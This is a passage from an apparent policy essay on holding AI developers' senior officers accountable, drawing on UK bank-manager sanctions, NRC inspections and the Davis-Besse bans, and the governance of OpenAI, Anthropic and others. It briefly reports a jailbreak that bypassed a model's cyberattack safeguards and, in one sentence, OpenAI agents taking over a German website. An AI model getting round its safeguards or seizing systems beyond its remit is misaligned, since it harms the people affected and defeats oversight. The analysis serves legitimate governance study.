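Abarca had helped to persuade TSB to postpone the migration from its original date of November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he never meant to migrate before the bank was ready. It did not find him dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. By then the PRA and the FCA had jointly fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank had paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

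Abarca's conduct would probably not have met the American test for removing a banker, which requires more serious fault. A manager can breach the British duty just by being too trusting. A developer's head of safety who relied on an outside evaluator's optimistic letter to approve a release would be in much the same position as Abarca.

But Abarca's penalty was only about a tenth of one year's income, and it did not come until five years after the failure and more than three years after he had left the role. The law firm Macfarlanes noted in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that the PRA had faulted Abarca's own conduct. It thought later cases might settle whether a senior manager could be liable for failings by subordinates. A written statement of responsibilities shows the regulator whom to investigate, but the regulator must still prove what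 that person did wrong.

### How a ban takes effect

A regulator can remove a manager from a particular post at a particular firm by withdrawing its approval, much as a removal order would. It can also ban the person more widely. Section 56 of the 2000 Act, reproduced in LexisNexis' *56 Prohibition orders*, lets either regulator make a prohibition order against anyone who appears to it not to be "a fit and proper person" to work in a regulated financial activity. The order may cover all such work or only certain roles.

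This test is looser than the American one. The regulator does not have to prove separately that the person caused harm or acted with a particular degree of fault. The test also covers competence, so an honest but incompetent manager could in principle be banned.

The procedure provides some of the protection that the test lacks. Under the Act's provisions on *Prohibition orders*, the regulator must first send the person a warning notice of the ban it proposes. The person can reply in writing and in a meeting. If the regulator still wants the ban, it issues a decision notice, and the person can then refer the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the regulators. The ban takes effect only when the regulator issues a final notice, after the Tribunal has ruled and any appeal has ended. In the United States, a ban on a banker usually applies during the appeal.

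The Tribunal hears the whole case again and can consider evidence that the regulator never had. It can set a fine itself, but it can only dismiss a challenge to a ban or send the decision back for the regulator to reconsider. It dismisses the challenge if, on the facts it has found, a reasonable regulator could have chosen a ban. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in Calcutt's case when it left the choice of sanction to the FDIC.

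British regulators have some powers that are quicker to use than a ban. Under the Act's *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*, a regulator can vary a senior manager's approval immediately if it reasonably considers this necessary, for example by attaching a condition. The FCA Handbook (2025) describes a similar power to restrict what a firm does. A regulator facing an urgent danger would therefore probably restrict the firm or narrow the manager's duties first, and seek a ban later.

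### The ban on Jes Staley

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In August 2019 the FCA asked the bank's chairman about press reports linking Staley to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier whom American prosecutors had just charged with sex trafficking. Barclays replied by letter that October that Staley had not had a close relationship with Epstein and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank. Staley had read a near-final draft of the letter and approved the wording.

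A month later JPMorgan, Staley's former employer, told the FCA that it had found emails between the two men, and the FCA used its compulsory powers to obtain them. In the emails Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The two had also been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. The FCA's case was that Staley had let Barclays mislead the regulator. It never alleged that he knew of Epstein's crimes or took part in them.

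Staley argued that the letter was meant only to assure the FCA that neither he nor Barclays had known of the crimes, not to define his friendship with Epstein. The Upper Tribunal's decision in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) rejected this argument because a false answer would still have been false even if the question had been narrow. The Tribunal asked whether Staley knew that the statements were inaccurate, whether he was aware that they might mislead the FCA, and whether it was unreasonable to take that risk. He conceded that taking the risk was unreasonable if the FCA could prove he was aware of it. The Tribunal found against him on the first two questions and concluded that he had been reckless, which in financial regulation shows a lack of integrity even without dishonesty.

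The FCA had made its case harder by keeping poor records of its telephone calls with the chairman. The official who made the calls could not say whether he had asked for the words about a close relationship. The emails were strong enough evidence to make up for this. But a regulator that relies on informal conversations with companies, as bank supervisors do and as Wills wants AI supervisors to do, needs to write down what it asks.

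The ban took effect on 23 July 2025, the date of the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), more than five and a half years after the FCA opened its investigation. It bars Staley from senior management and other roles of significant influence in regulated finance. He kept running Barclays for nearly two years of the investigation and left at about the time the FCA sent him its preliminary conclusions.

His employer, Barclays, punished him sooner, freezing his unvested shares in January 2022 and cancelling his long-term awards in June 2023, after the decision notice. Two of these awards had a nominal value of about £3.3 million each, though the payout depended on performance. Losing them may have cost him more than the fine, which the Tribunal cut from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because he would never receive the shares.

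Other contested bans have also taken years. The FCA decided in 2021 to ban Markos Markou, who ran a mortgage broker. The Upper Tribunal told it to reconsider in April 2023, the Court of Appeal restored the ban in December 2024, and the UK Supreme Court (2025) refused a further appeal the following June. The FCA issued its final notice only after that refusal. Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that, in a 2026 case about pension advice, the Tribunal upheld two bans but sharply reduced the fines, partly because of delay.

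### Whether managers behave differently

Critics of the regime complain that regulators sanction few senior managers. In April 2022, six years after it began, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime, according to Macfarlanes. The firm expected more fines within two years. But an investigation can close without a penalty, so these figures do not measure how many managers the FCA punished.

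Supporters can reply that the regime works mainly through approval and record-keeping, because managers take more care when they know that a regulator has vetted them and holds a list of their responsibilities. There is some indirect evidence for this. Firms told HM Treasury that the prospect of individual accountability deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans, from taking senior posts. If the firms are right, executives take the personal risk seriously, but this does not prove that they behave better once appointed, and the regime may also drive away good candidates.

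The two cases are less encouraging, because they show that neither a written duty nor an earlier fine is enough by itself to prevent failures. Abarca's responsibility for SABIS was clear and in writing, but he still relied too heavily on its letter. The regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, and a year later he approved the misleading letter about Epstein. Two failures can't show how often the regime prevented others.

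Official reviews have examined the rules' costs more closely than their effect on conduct. Drawing on a call for evidence in 2023 and a consultation in 2025 that received 58 responses, the Treasury concluded that several of the statutory requirements did not further improve governance or conduct. Firms complained most about the annual certificates, which required thousands of separate assessments at large employers. Many of the respondents were firms that bear these costs, or their trade associations, so they were better placed to judge the burden than the benefit. A small minority defended the certificates, saying they supported accountability below the top level.

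### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. They consulted on reforms in July 2025, and in April 2026 the regulators finalised a first set of changes that needed no new legislation. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) includes changes to criminal record checks, statements of responsibilities and temporary cover for absent managers. Most took effect on 24 April, and others followed in July and September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026).

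The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. The Treasury intends to remove the certification scheme and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute, and let the regulators write their own rules on both. It would also let firms fill some senior posts by doing their own checks and then notifying the regulator, instead of seeking approval. By May 2026 the government had put the necessary provisions into draft financial services legislation, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Prohibition orders would remain, and managers appointed by notification would be subject to the same rules as everyone else.

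These reforms would loosen the controls that supporters cite when critics complain that sanctions are rare. Some respondents warned that, without a regulator's approval, a firm might appoint an unsuitable manager under pressure from its parent company. The Treasury replies that regulators could still insist on approving appointments at particular firms and could intervene afterwards. Those safeguards may be adequate for a minor post, but they would be a poor substitute for mandatory approval of a chief executive, since Staley's case took more than five years.

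The cost argument is much weaker for frontier AI. Most of the complaints are about certifying large numbers of junior staff across a whole industry. A regime for a handful of AI developers would involve far less paperwork if it required approval and a statement of responsibilities only for the few officers who decide on training, security and release.

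## Nuclear plants: resident inspectors and bans on individuals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and keeps its own inspectors at each one. It can also ban a person from the industry immediately and hear their defence later. The Davis-Besse case, in which acid corroded a hole in the reactor vessel of an Ohio plant, is a hard test of both powers.

### Inspectors with an office at the plant

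The NRC's predecessor began a trial of stationing inspectors at plants in 1974. The NRC expanded the scheme quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and by 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors.

The plant's operator must give resident inspectors an office. The suggested size in 10 CFR 50.70, reproduced by FindLaw, is 250 square feet. Once inspectors have identified themselves and complied with the security and radiation rules, the operator must also give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees have. A resident inspector can therefore examine equipment such as a pump without an appointment or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

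Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, and the NRC worries that they will become too friendly with the people they inspect. It discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, makes them disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors, and reassigns them after seven years at most (NRC, 2022). They also inspect other sites to stay objective. The seven-year limit is a compromise, since the time that teaches an inspector a plant's weaknesses also allows friendships to form there.

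When inspectors find a fault, the NRC considers it alongside statistics on the plant's performance. It gives plants that perform well a normal level of inspection and inspects those with problems more. Its response to a violation depends on how the violation could affect safety. In serious cases it can change, suspend or revoke the operator's licence, or shut the plant down.

### What the operator told the NRC about Davis-Besse

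The lid, or head, of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel has 69 nozzles for the mechanisms that move the control rods. On 3 August 2001, amid concern about cracked nozzles, the NRC asked every operator of a pressurised-water reactor what leaks and cracks it had found and how it had inspected the head. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, had to answer in writing and under oath. Unless it could justify waiting, it would have to shut the reactor down for an inspection by the end of the year.

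The NRC's later order against David Geisen, the plant's manager of design engineering, describes FirstEnergy's answers in detail (Federal Register, 2006). In September the company reported that its inspection in 2000 had found no visible evidence of leaking nozzles, but left out that thick deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the reactor's cooling water, had prevented its staff from seeing many of them. In October it reported how many nozzles staff had viewed at each of three inspections, but the NRC later concluded that they had viewed fewer. FirstEnergy then sent photographs, many of which were mislabeled. Several were copies of other photographs with the labels changed, and none showed the heavy deposits.

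The NRC relied partly on these answers when it let the plant run until February 2002. FirstEnergy then shut it down, found cracks in three nozzles and, on 6 March, discovered a cavity in the head, 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. Acid leaking through the cracks had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a quarter of an inch thick to hold in the pressurised cooling water.

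### What the inspectors missed

The NRC had been stationing inspectors at every operating plant for two decades, yet it learned of the cavity from FirstEnergy, partly because the reactor head was hard to see. Insulation covered the head, leaving a gap of only about two inches at the top. About every two years, when the reactor was shut down for refuelling, FirstEnergy's staff examined the head by pushing a small camera through openings near the bottom. A resident inspector could have walked around the plant every day without seeing the deposits.

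Some of the joints above the head, called flanges, were leaking, and FirstEnergy attributed the acid deposits to these less alarming leaks. Anyone who accepted this explanation might have known about the acid without suspecting the nozzles.

But FirstEnergy's records contradicted what it told the NRC. A company report from 1996 estimated that staff had been able to inspect only 50 to 60% of the head. An internal memorandum from June 2001 recorded that leakage had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles, and the company had videotapes of the deposits. An inspector who compared any of this with the September letter would have had good reason to doubt it. The order against Geisen does not cover the residents' work, so it does not show whether they never asked for these records or saw them and misjudged the danger.

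### Deliberate misconduct and immediate orders

The NRC requires operators to give it information that is complete and accurate in every important respect, and an operator can break this rule by mistake. Individuals are covered by a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.5, which they break only through deliberate misconduct. The part of that rule the NRC used against Geisen forbids a person to give the operator or the NRC information he knows is materially incomplete or inaccurate.

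The nuclear rule requires more fault than the British duty to take reasonable steps. Carlos Abarca, the TSB executive who trusted a supplier's letter too readily, would probably not have broken the nuclear rule. It also seems narrower than the American test for removing a banker, under which wilful disregard can be enough without dishonesty.

Another regulation, 10 CFR 2.202, lets the NRC's staff issue an order against a person that takes effect immediately, much like the interim suspension of a banker. The staff need "adequate evidence", a standard close to the probable cause that American police need for an arrest. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys’ Fees)* (2011) explains that the staff's information must be reasonably trustworthy, and strong enough to convince a cautious person both of the charges and of the need for an order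 to keep the public safe. The evidence may still be in dispute when the staff issue the order.

The person has 20 days to ask for a hearing before the board, a panel of administrative judges within the NRC. He can also ask the board to lift the order's immediate effect in the meantime by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". At the hearing the staff must prove that the charge is more likely true than not, so the board can overturn an order that was lawful when issued, even on much the same evidence.

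### The ban on David Geisen

On 4 January 2006 the NRC banned Geisen from all work under its licences for five years, with immediate effect. FirstEnergy's internal forms listed him as the manager responsible for making sure its answers were complete and accurate, and he had signed off on all three letters. He had also presented the company's case to NRC officials.

The NRC announced orders against three other former employees at the same time, according to its news release. It banned two of them for five years and the third for one year. The four were managers and engineers at the plant, and none was a chief executive.

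Geisen asked for a hearing in February, but prosecutors were pursuing a criminal case against him and the NRC's staff wanted to wait for the result. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006) records that in July the commissioners who head the agency refused to delay the hearing. They later ruled again to avoid potential conflicts, and the hearing did not open until December 2008, nearly three years after the ban began.

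By then Geisen had admitted that some of his statements to the NRC were false. The dispute was about whether he had known it at the time. The NRC staff presented reports he had signed and emails he had received, but most of these showed only what he could have known. A consultant's record of a March 2002 interview with him seemed more direct. According to the record, Geisen said he had realised in August 2001, while reviewing the videotapes to prepare for dealing with the NRC, that plant staff had not completely cleaned the head. But two of the three judges found that this could not be reconciled with the other evidence about what he was doing that August, and gave it no weight.

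In August 2009 those two judges set the ban aside because the staff had not proved that Geisen knew his statements were false. The third judge would have upheld it because Geisen had read, discussed or approved so many documents describing the problem. The commissioners affirmed the majority's decision a year later, but added that the board could plausibly have decided the other way.

A jury decided the other way, convicting Geisen on three counts of concealing a material fact and making false statements to the NRC. The evidence was essentially the same letters and conversations, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. The jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the board's, though the trial judge called it a "close case". The NRC therefore had evidence for banning Geisen, but careful people disagreed about what he knew.

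### Acting first and hearing the person afterwards

More than three and a half years of the five-year ban had passed when the board set it aside, and only about four months of the original term remained when the commissioners affirmed that decision. Geisen had a real right to a hearing, but the decision came too late to restore most of what he had lost.

He then asked the NRC to pay more than $250,000 in legal costs. The board refused, partly because the law on costs did not cover this kind of hearing and partly because the staff's case had been reasonable. FirstEnergy had promised to pay for his lawyers unless it found that he had committed deliberate misconduct, so he may not have paid them himself. An officer without such a promise might have had to give up the case.

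The NRC's claim of urgency is hard to accept. Its investigators issued their report in August 2003, more than 28 months before the ban. Two of the board's judges, including the one who thought Geisen guilty, noted that there had been "ample time" to give him some kind of hearing first. The staff admitted that the process could have been better. They may have waited to avoid disturbing the criminal investigation, but they issued the ban before it ended.

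A later case suggests that the protection against hasty orders can work. The NRC banned Joseph Shea, a former vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority, for five years over alleged discrimination against employees. The board lifted the ban's immediate effect, according to Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness*. The NRC later withdrew its whole case against the authority, according to Pillsbury, the authority's law firm. Andrew Siemaszko, another Davis-Besse engineer, instead settled and accepted a ban until April 2010, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*.

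An AI regulator with the same power should have to show why it cannot wait for a hearing. Immediate suspension is reasonable if the regulator has just learned that an officer lied about a dangerous model and that officer still decides whether to release it. If its investigators finished their work two years ago, the regulator can hear the officer first. A suspension should also lapse unless a hearing begins within a fixed number of weeks, because otherwise the regulator has little reason to hurry once the officer is suspended.

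The case also bears on how much fault the law should require. Geisen was the named manager responsible for the accuracy of letters that proved inaccurate. Under a duty like the British one, the NRC could have asked whether he took reasonable steps to check them. A failure to do so would probably have been easier to prove than what was in his mind. It might justify a fine or a narrower restriction, with a long ban from the industry kept for people who knowingly mislead the regulator. Many officers at AI developers will similarly sign safety reports that others have drafted.

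### Presence, access and knowledge

Bennett thinks the common picture of strict AI regulation is misleading. It has officials working in a laboratory's offices, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at a nuclear plant. His "dedicated continuous supervision" combines the broad access and discretion that Wills wants with constant monitoring by a team that studies a single company. Whether the team works on site is a practical matter. In banking, he notes, the OCC tends to station staff at large banks, while British regulators tend not to.

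Bennett would give AI supervisors the evidence that a developer's own safety staff use, such as logs of a model's outputs, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and versions of the model without the usual safeguards. Supervisors would receive frequent reports and automatic data feeds, meet staff regularly, ask unscheduled questions and sometimes examine one subject in depth. They would need to visit mainly to study a model's internal workings securely. Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so the teams could be large. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight biggest bank holding companies.

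The Davis-Besse case supports his view on physical presence. The resident inspectors worked a short walk from the reactor, but the useful evidence was on videotapes and in company files, which a specialist could have studied anywhere.

The case supports the rest of his argument less well. Resident inspectors had standing access to the plant and could spend up to seven years getting to know it, yet the NRC still missed the corrosion. The NRC also had the power to ask questions, and FirstEnergy answered them under oath. The NRC needed someone to compare those answers with the original records before it let the reactor keep running.

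Bennett wants supervisors to start by judging whether a company manages its risks well, and to look deeper when they have doubts. This might have failed at Davis-Besse, because the company wrote its letters to remove doubts. Bennett concedes that supervisors depend on companies to select and summarise information, but replies that the problem is even worse in other kinds of regulation. He is probably right, but this dependence is still a reason to check raw records at random, even when a company's reports look good. He mentions spot checks only briefly. Davis-Besse suggests that they should be routine, and an evaluator embedded in an AI laboratory would need to make them too.

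A team devoted to one company may also miss problems that appear elsewhere first. In 2001 the NRC questioned all operators of the same type of reactor, and FirstEnergy's replies compared Davis-Besse with Oconee and Arkansas Nuclear One, which had already had leaks. Bennett also proposes examining the same subject across several companies, mainly to prevent capture and to catch risks that spread between them. Such examinations would be just as useful for finding a fault that several developers share.

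AI supervisors would have one advantage over the NRC, because they could read a developer's logs at any time, without waiting two years for a shutdown. But there would be far too many logs for people to read, so supervisors would have to choose samples themselves or rely on software to choose them.

The NRC may soon come close to testing Bennett's claim. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%, according to an internal document that CNN saw. Officials said the cuts would not affect resident inspectors. They would fall on inspectors who visit plants to check areas such as security, radiation protection and emergency planning. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, pointed to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where the operator's self-inspections had overlooked safety problems. If Davis-Besse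 is any guide, the NRC would keep its most visible inspectors but lose some of the expertise it needs to question what an operator tells it.

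## Removing directors under company, charity and securities law

No AI regulator can dismiss the head of a frontier developer, but the developer's board of directors usually can, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. State attorneys general supervise charities, including the one that controls OpenAI, and have some power over the people who run them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can seek to ban people from running public companies.

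### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's directors still controlled the business that built and sold its models. They had no duty to make money for the business's investors. On 17 November they announced that Sam Altman would leave the board and his post as chief executive, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would replace him temporarily (OpenAI, 2023). They said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*). Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day.

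Like the charge against Jes Staley at Barclays, this one concerned honesty towards an overseer. The Financial Conduct Authority had to set out its evidence against Staley and defend it before a tribunal, but OpenAI's directors did not have to prove their case to anyone. This made the dismissal quick but left them with little to show people who doubted them. According to *The CEO Is Out In*, Emmett Shear, whom they appointed interim chief executive two days after Murati, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

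*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after Altman's dismissal. Many of them owned valuable equity in OpenAI, and the dismissal seemed likely to wreck a valuation of more than $80 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, joined venture capitalists in pressing for Altman's return. He was back after five days, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. All but one of the original directors left the board.

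OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make his staff stay under a new chief executive. A regulator would have the same difficulty, since a prohibition order against a chief executive would not stop colleagues from leaving. The regulator would therefore need to know who could run the company immediately afterwards, especially if safety staff might also leave.

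Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, blame OpenAI's structure and compare it with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that independent directors, whom it could not remove, would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors objected to sales in the West Bank and announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently.

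Fried and Reiter conclude that overseers who answer to nobody can hurt investors and also defeat their own purpose. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start possible competitors. That description is fair, but two companies are a very small sample. OpenAI's directors might also have kept more support under the same structure if they had explained themselves properly.

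### What the attorneys general agreed with OpenAI

In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 after OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

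Under the version they accepted in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

Under the terms, the company's directors may consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Several proposed laws would give that power to the government. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

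Neither attorney general gained the power to order such a halt, or to appoint or remove any particular person. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI provides for meetings with senior managers every quarter and with members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the company. The attorney general can hire experts to examine these proposals at the Foundation's expense. A court in San Francisco decides any disputes between the two sides about the terms.

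The attorneys general also keep their existing powers. California law lets the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it is unclear whether a California court would apply that rule to its directors. Even if it did, the attorney general would have to prove personal fault. The rule also covers only directors of the charity, not officers of the company it owns.

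A public official who wanted Altman gone would therefore have to rely on the Foundation, whose board could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, according to Gioino, so the Foundation's board would mostly be judging its own members. The Californian agreement required only one director besides Kolter to serve on the Foundation's board alone, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. He said this before the new structure had been tried. But the nonprofit did try to impose its values in 2023, if concern about safety was among its reasons for dismissing Altman. Nearly all the directors who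 dismissed him have since left.

### Bars under securities law

The SEC can ask a federal court to bar a person from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Under section 21(d)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, it must show that the person broke the law against securities fraud and that the conduct demonstrates "unfitness" to serve. The test was "substantial unfitness" until 2002, when Congress removed the word "substantial" after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Congress also let the SEC impose bars itself after an administrative hearing.

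The statute does not define unfitness. Judges usually consider how serious the fraud was, how deliberately the person acted, what position they held, what they stood to gain, whether they have done it before and whether they are likely to do it again. A bar can be permanent or last for a set period. It resembles a prohibition order more than a removal order because it applies to every public company, though the person can still run a private one.

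The SEC has threatened Elon Musk, who now leads a frontier developer, with a bar. On 7 August 2018 Musk, then chairman and chief executive of Tesla, wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking the company private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him on 27 September, alleging that he had not discussed the price with any potential backer. It asked the court for a bar, which would have forced him out of both jobs.

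Musk settled two days later without admitting or denying the charge. He gave up the chair for three years but remained chief executive. He and Tesla paid $20 million each, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors and to supervise his public statements. In 2023 a jury found in his favour in a lawsuit investors had brought over the same posts, so the SEC might not have won at trial.

Musk's case took less than eight weeks, compared with more than five years for Staley's. It was quick only because Musk settled, which he had good reason to do because he might otherwise have lost Tesla altogether. A power to remove officers can therefore have an effect without a final order, but the effect here was modest because Musk went on running the company.

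### When a developer lists its shares

Securities fraud is illegal at private companies too, but a bar covers only posts at companies that have registered their shares or must file public reports. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so a bar could now force Dario Amodei out of his job. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been public for years.

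OpenAI is the exception. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reported that it postponed its listing because Altman thought it would be unwise to go public now. It may explore a listing as early as next year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Until it lists, a bar would probably leave Altman free to run OpenAI but not a listed rival. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure deters investors, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement.

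A listed company must also keep investors informed about its finances and the main risks to its business, which gives the SEC an indirect interest in safety. If a developer assured shareholders that its models were under control while its officers knew of a serious breach, the false assurance could be securities fraud. A listed company that stayed silent about an incident, as OpenAI did about the German website its agents had taken over, might face the same question if the incident was important to investors.

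The opposite case is less likely to cause legal trouble. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Investors who have read this would struggle to claim that Anthropic deceived them if it later held back a dangerous model.

### Who can dismiss each chief executive

A chief executive normally answers to the board, which answers to whoever elects it. At the leading developers, ordinary investors rarely have the deciding vote.

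| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who controls that decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director |
| Anthropic | The company's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most directors |
| Google | Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | The company's board | Mark Zuckerberg |
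| xAI | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares | Elon Musk |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are independent and have no financial stake in the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they can replace most of the directors, who could then dismiss him. An Anthropic spokesperson drew the same distinction in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Removing him this way would take longer than dismissing him directly, and the trustees would have to find directors who agreed with them.

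Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They decide by majority among themselves how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have two of the seven votes, so the other founders can outvote them. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, even if all the public shareholders vote together. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board committee that handles nominations and corporate governance, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq would normally require that committee to be independent, but it exempts companies where one holder controls the board.

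When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust's power over the board. Fried thinks this "kill switch" makes the trust safer for investors, because trustees who know they can lose their power will not overuse it. But he and Reiter concede that it also makes the trustees less able to protect the public. The full terms were not public. If the investors' power survived the listing and the founders' votes count towards the required majority, outside investors probably need the founders' support to use it.

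Page and Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. They could have Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, removed, and other shareholders would need the support of at least one of them to do so. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is an employee of the group, and Alphabet's management can replace him without a shareholder vote.

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Meta's directors could in principle dismiss him, but he could then vote them out and return. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings for years. Those shareholders did not have enough votes to defeat Zuckerberg.

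Musk is even more secure. He has 85% of SpaceX's votes, and only holders of its Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). He owns most of those shares, so the board cannot dismiss him without his consent. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, in their *Letter to SpaceX*, objected on behalf of large public pension funds that this made him "essentially" unfireable. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII) wants such special voting rights to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. CII (2026) noted in its own letter that SpaceX's special voting rights have no time limit. In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, enough to be influential while still allowing others to overturn him.

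A regulator that wanted to remove Musk or Zuckerberg would have to limit his voting power as well as remove him from his job. Otherwise he could choose the board and his own successor. American bank regulators can act against controlling shareholders as well as officers, and an AI law would need to give regulators a similar power.

### Whom these powers protect

Suppose a chief executive tells investors honestly that a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, but releases it anyway because he expects large profits. The SEC would have no fraud to punish, and shareholders who expected to profit would have little reason to object. A Delaware court can remove a director who has committed certain crimes or acted disloyally, but only to prevent irreparable harm to the corporation, so harm to the hospitals would not be enough.

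OpenAI is a partial exception, because the Foundation's charitable purpose is to benefit humanity. An attorney general could argue that a reckless release violated that purpose. But this protection exists only because OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and no charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's trust has a similar aim, but private trustees decide whether to pursue it.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita argued soon after Altman's dismissal that corporate governance might help for a while but could not replace public control of catastrophic risks, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Fried and Reiter give a further reason, which is that if a cautious board at one developer gives up a profitable but dangerous product, a rival without such a board can sell it instead. Even a board free to dismiss its own chief executive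 could not dismiss the rival's.

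## Acting without a court: the June 2026 halt of Anthropic's models and the constitutional limits

The federal government can act against any American developer, whereas a cautious board can hold back only its own company's products. In June 2026 the government acted against Anthropic without asking a judge.

### The halt and how it ended

In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave the public many of the abilities of its more restricted model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak that bypassed them. Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials then asked Anthropic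 to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

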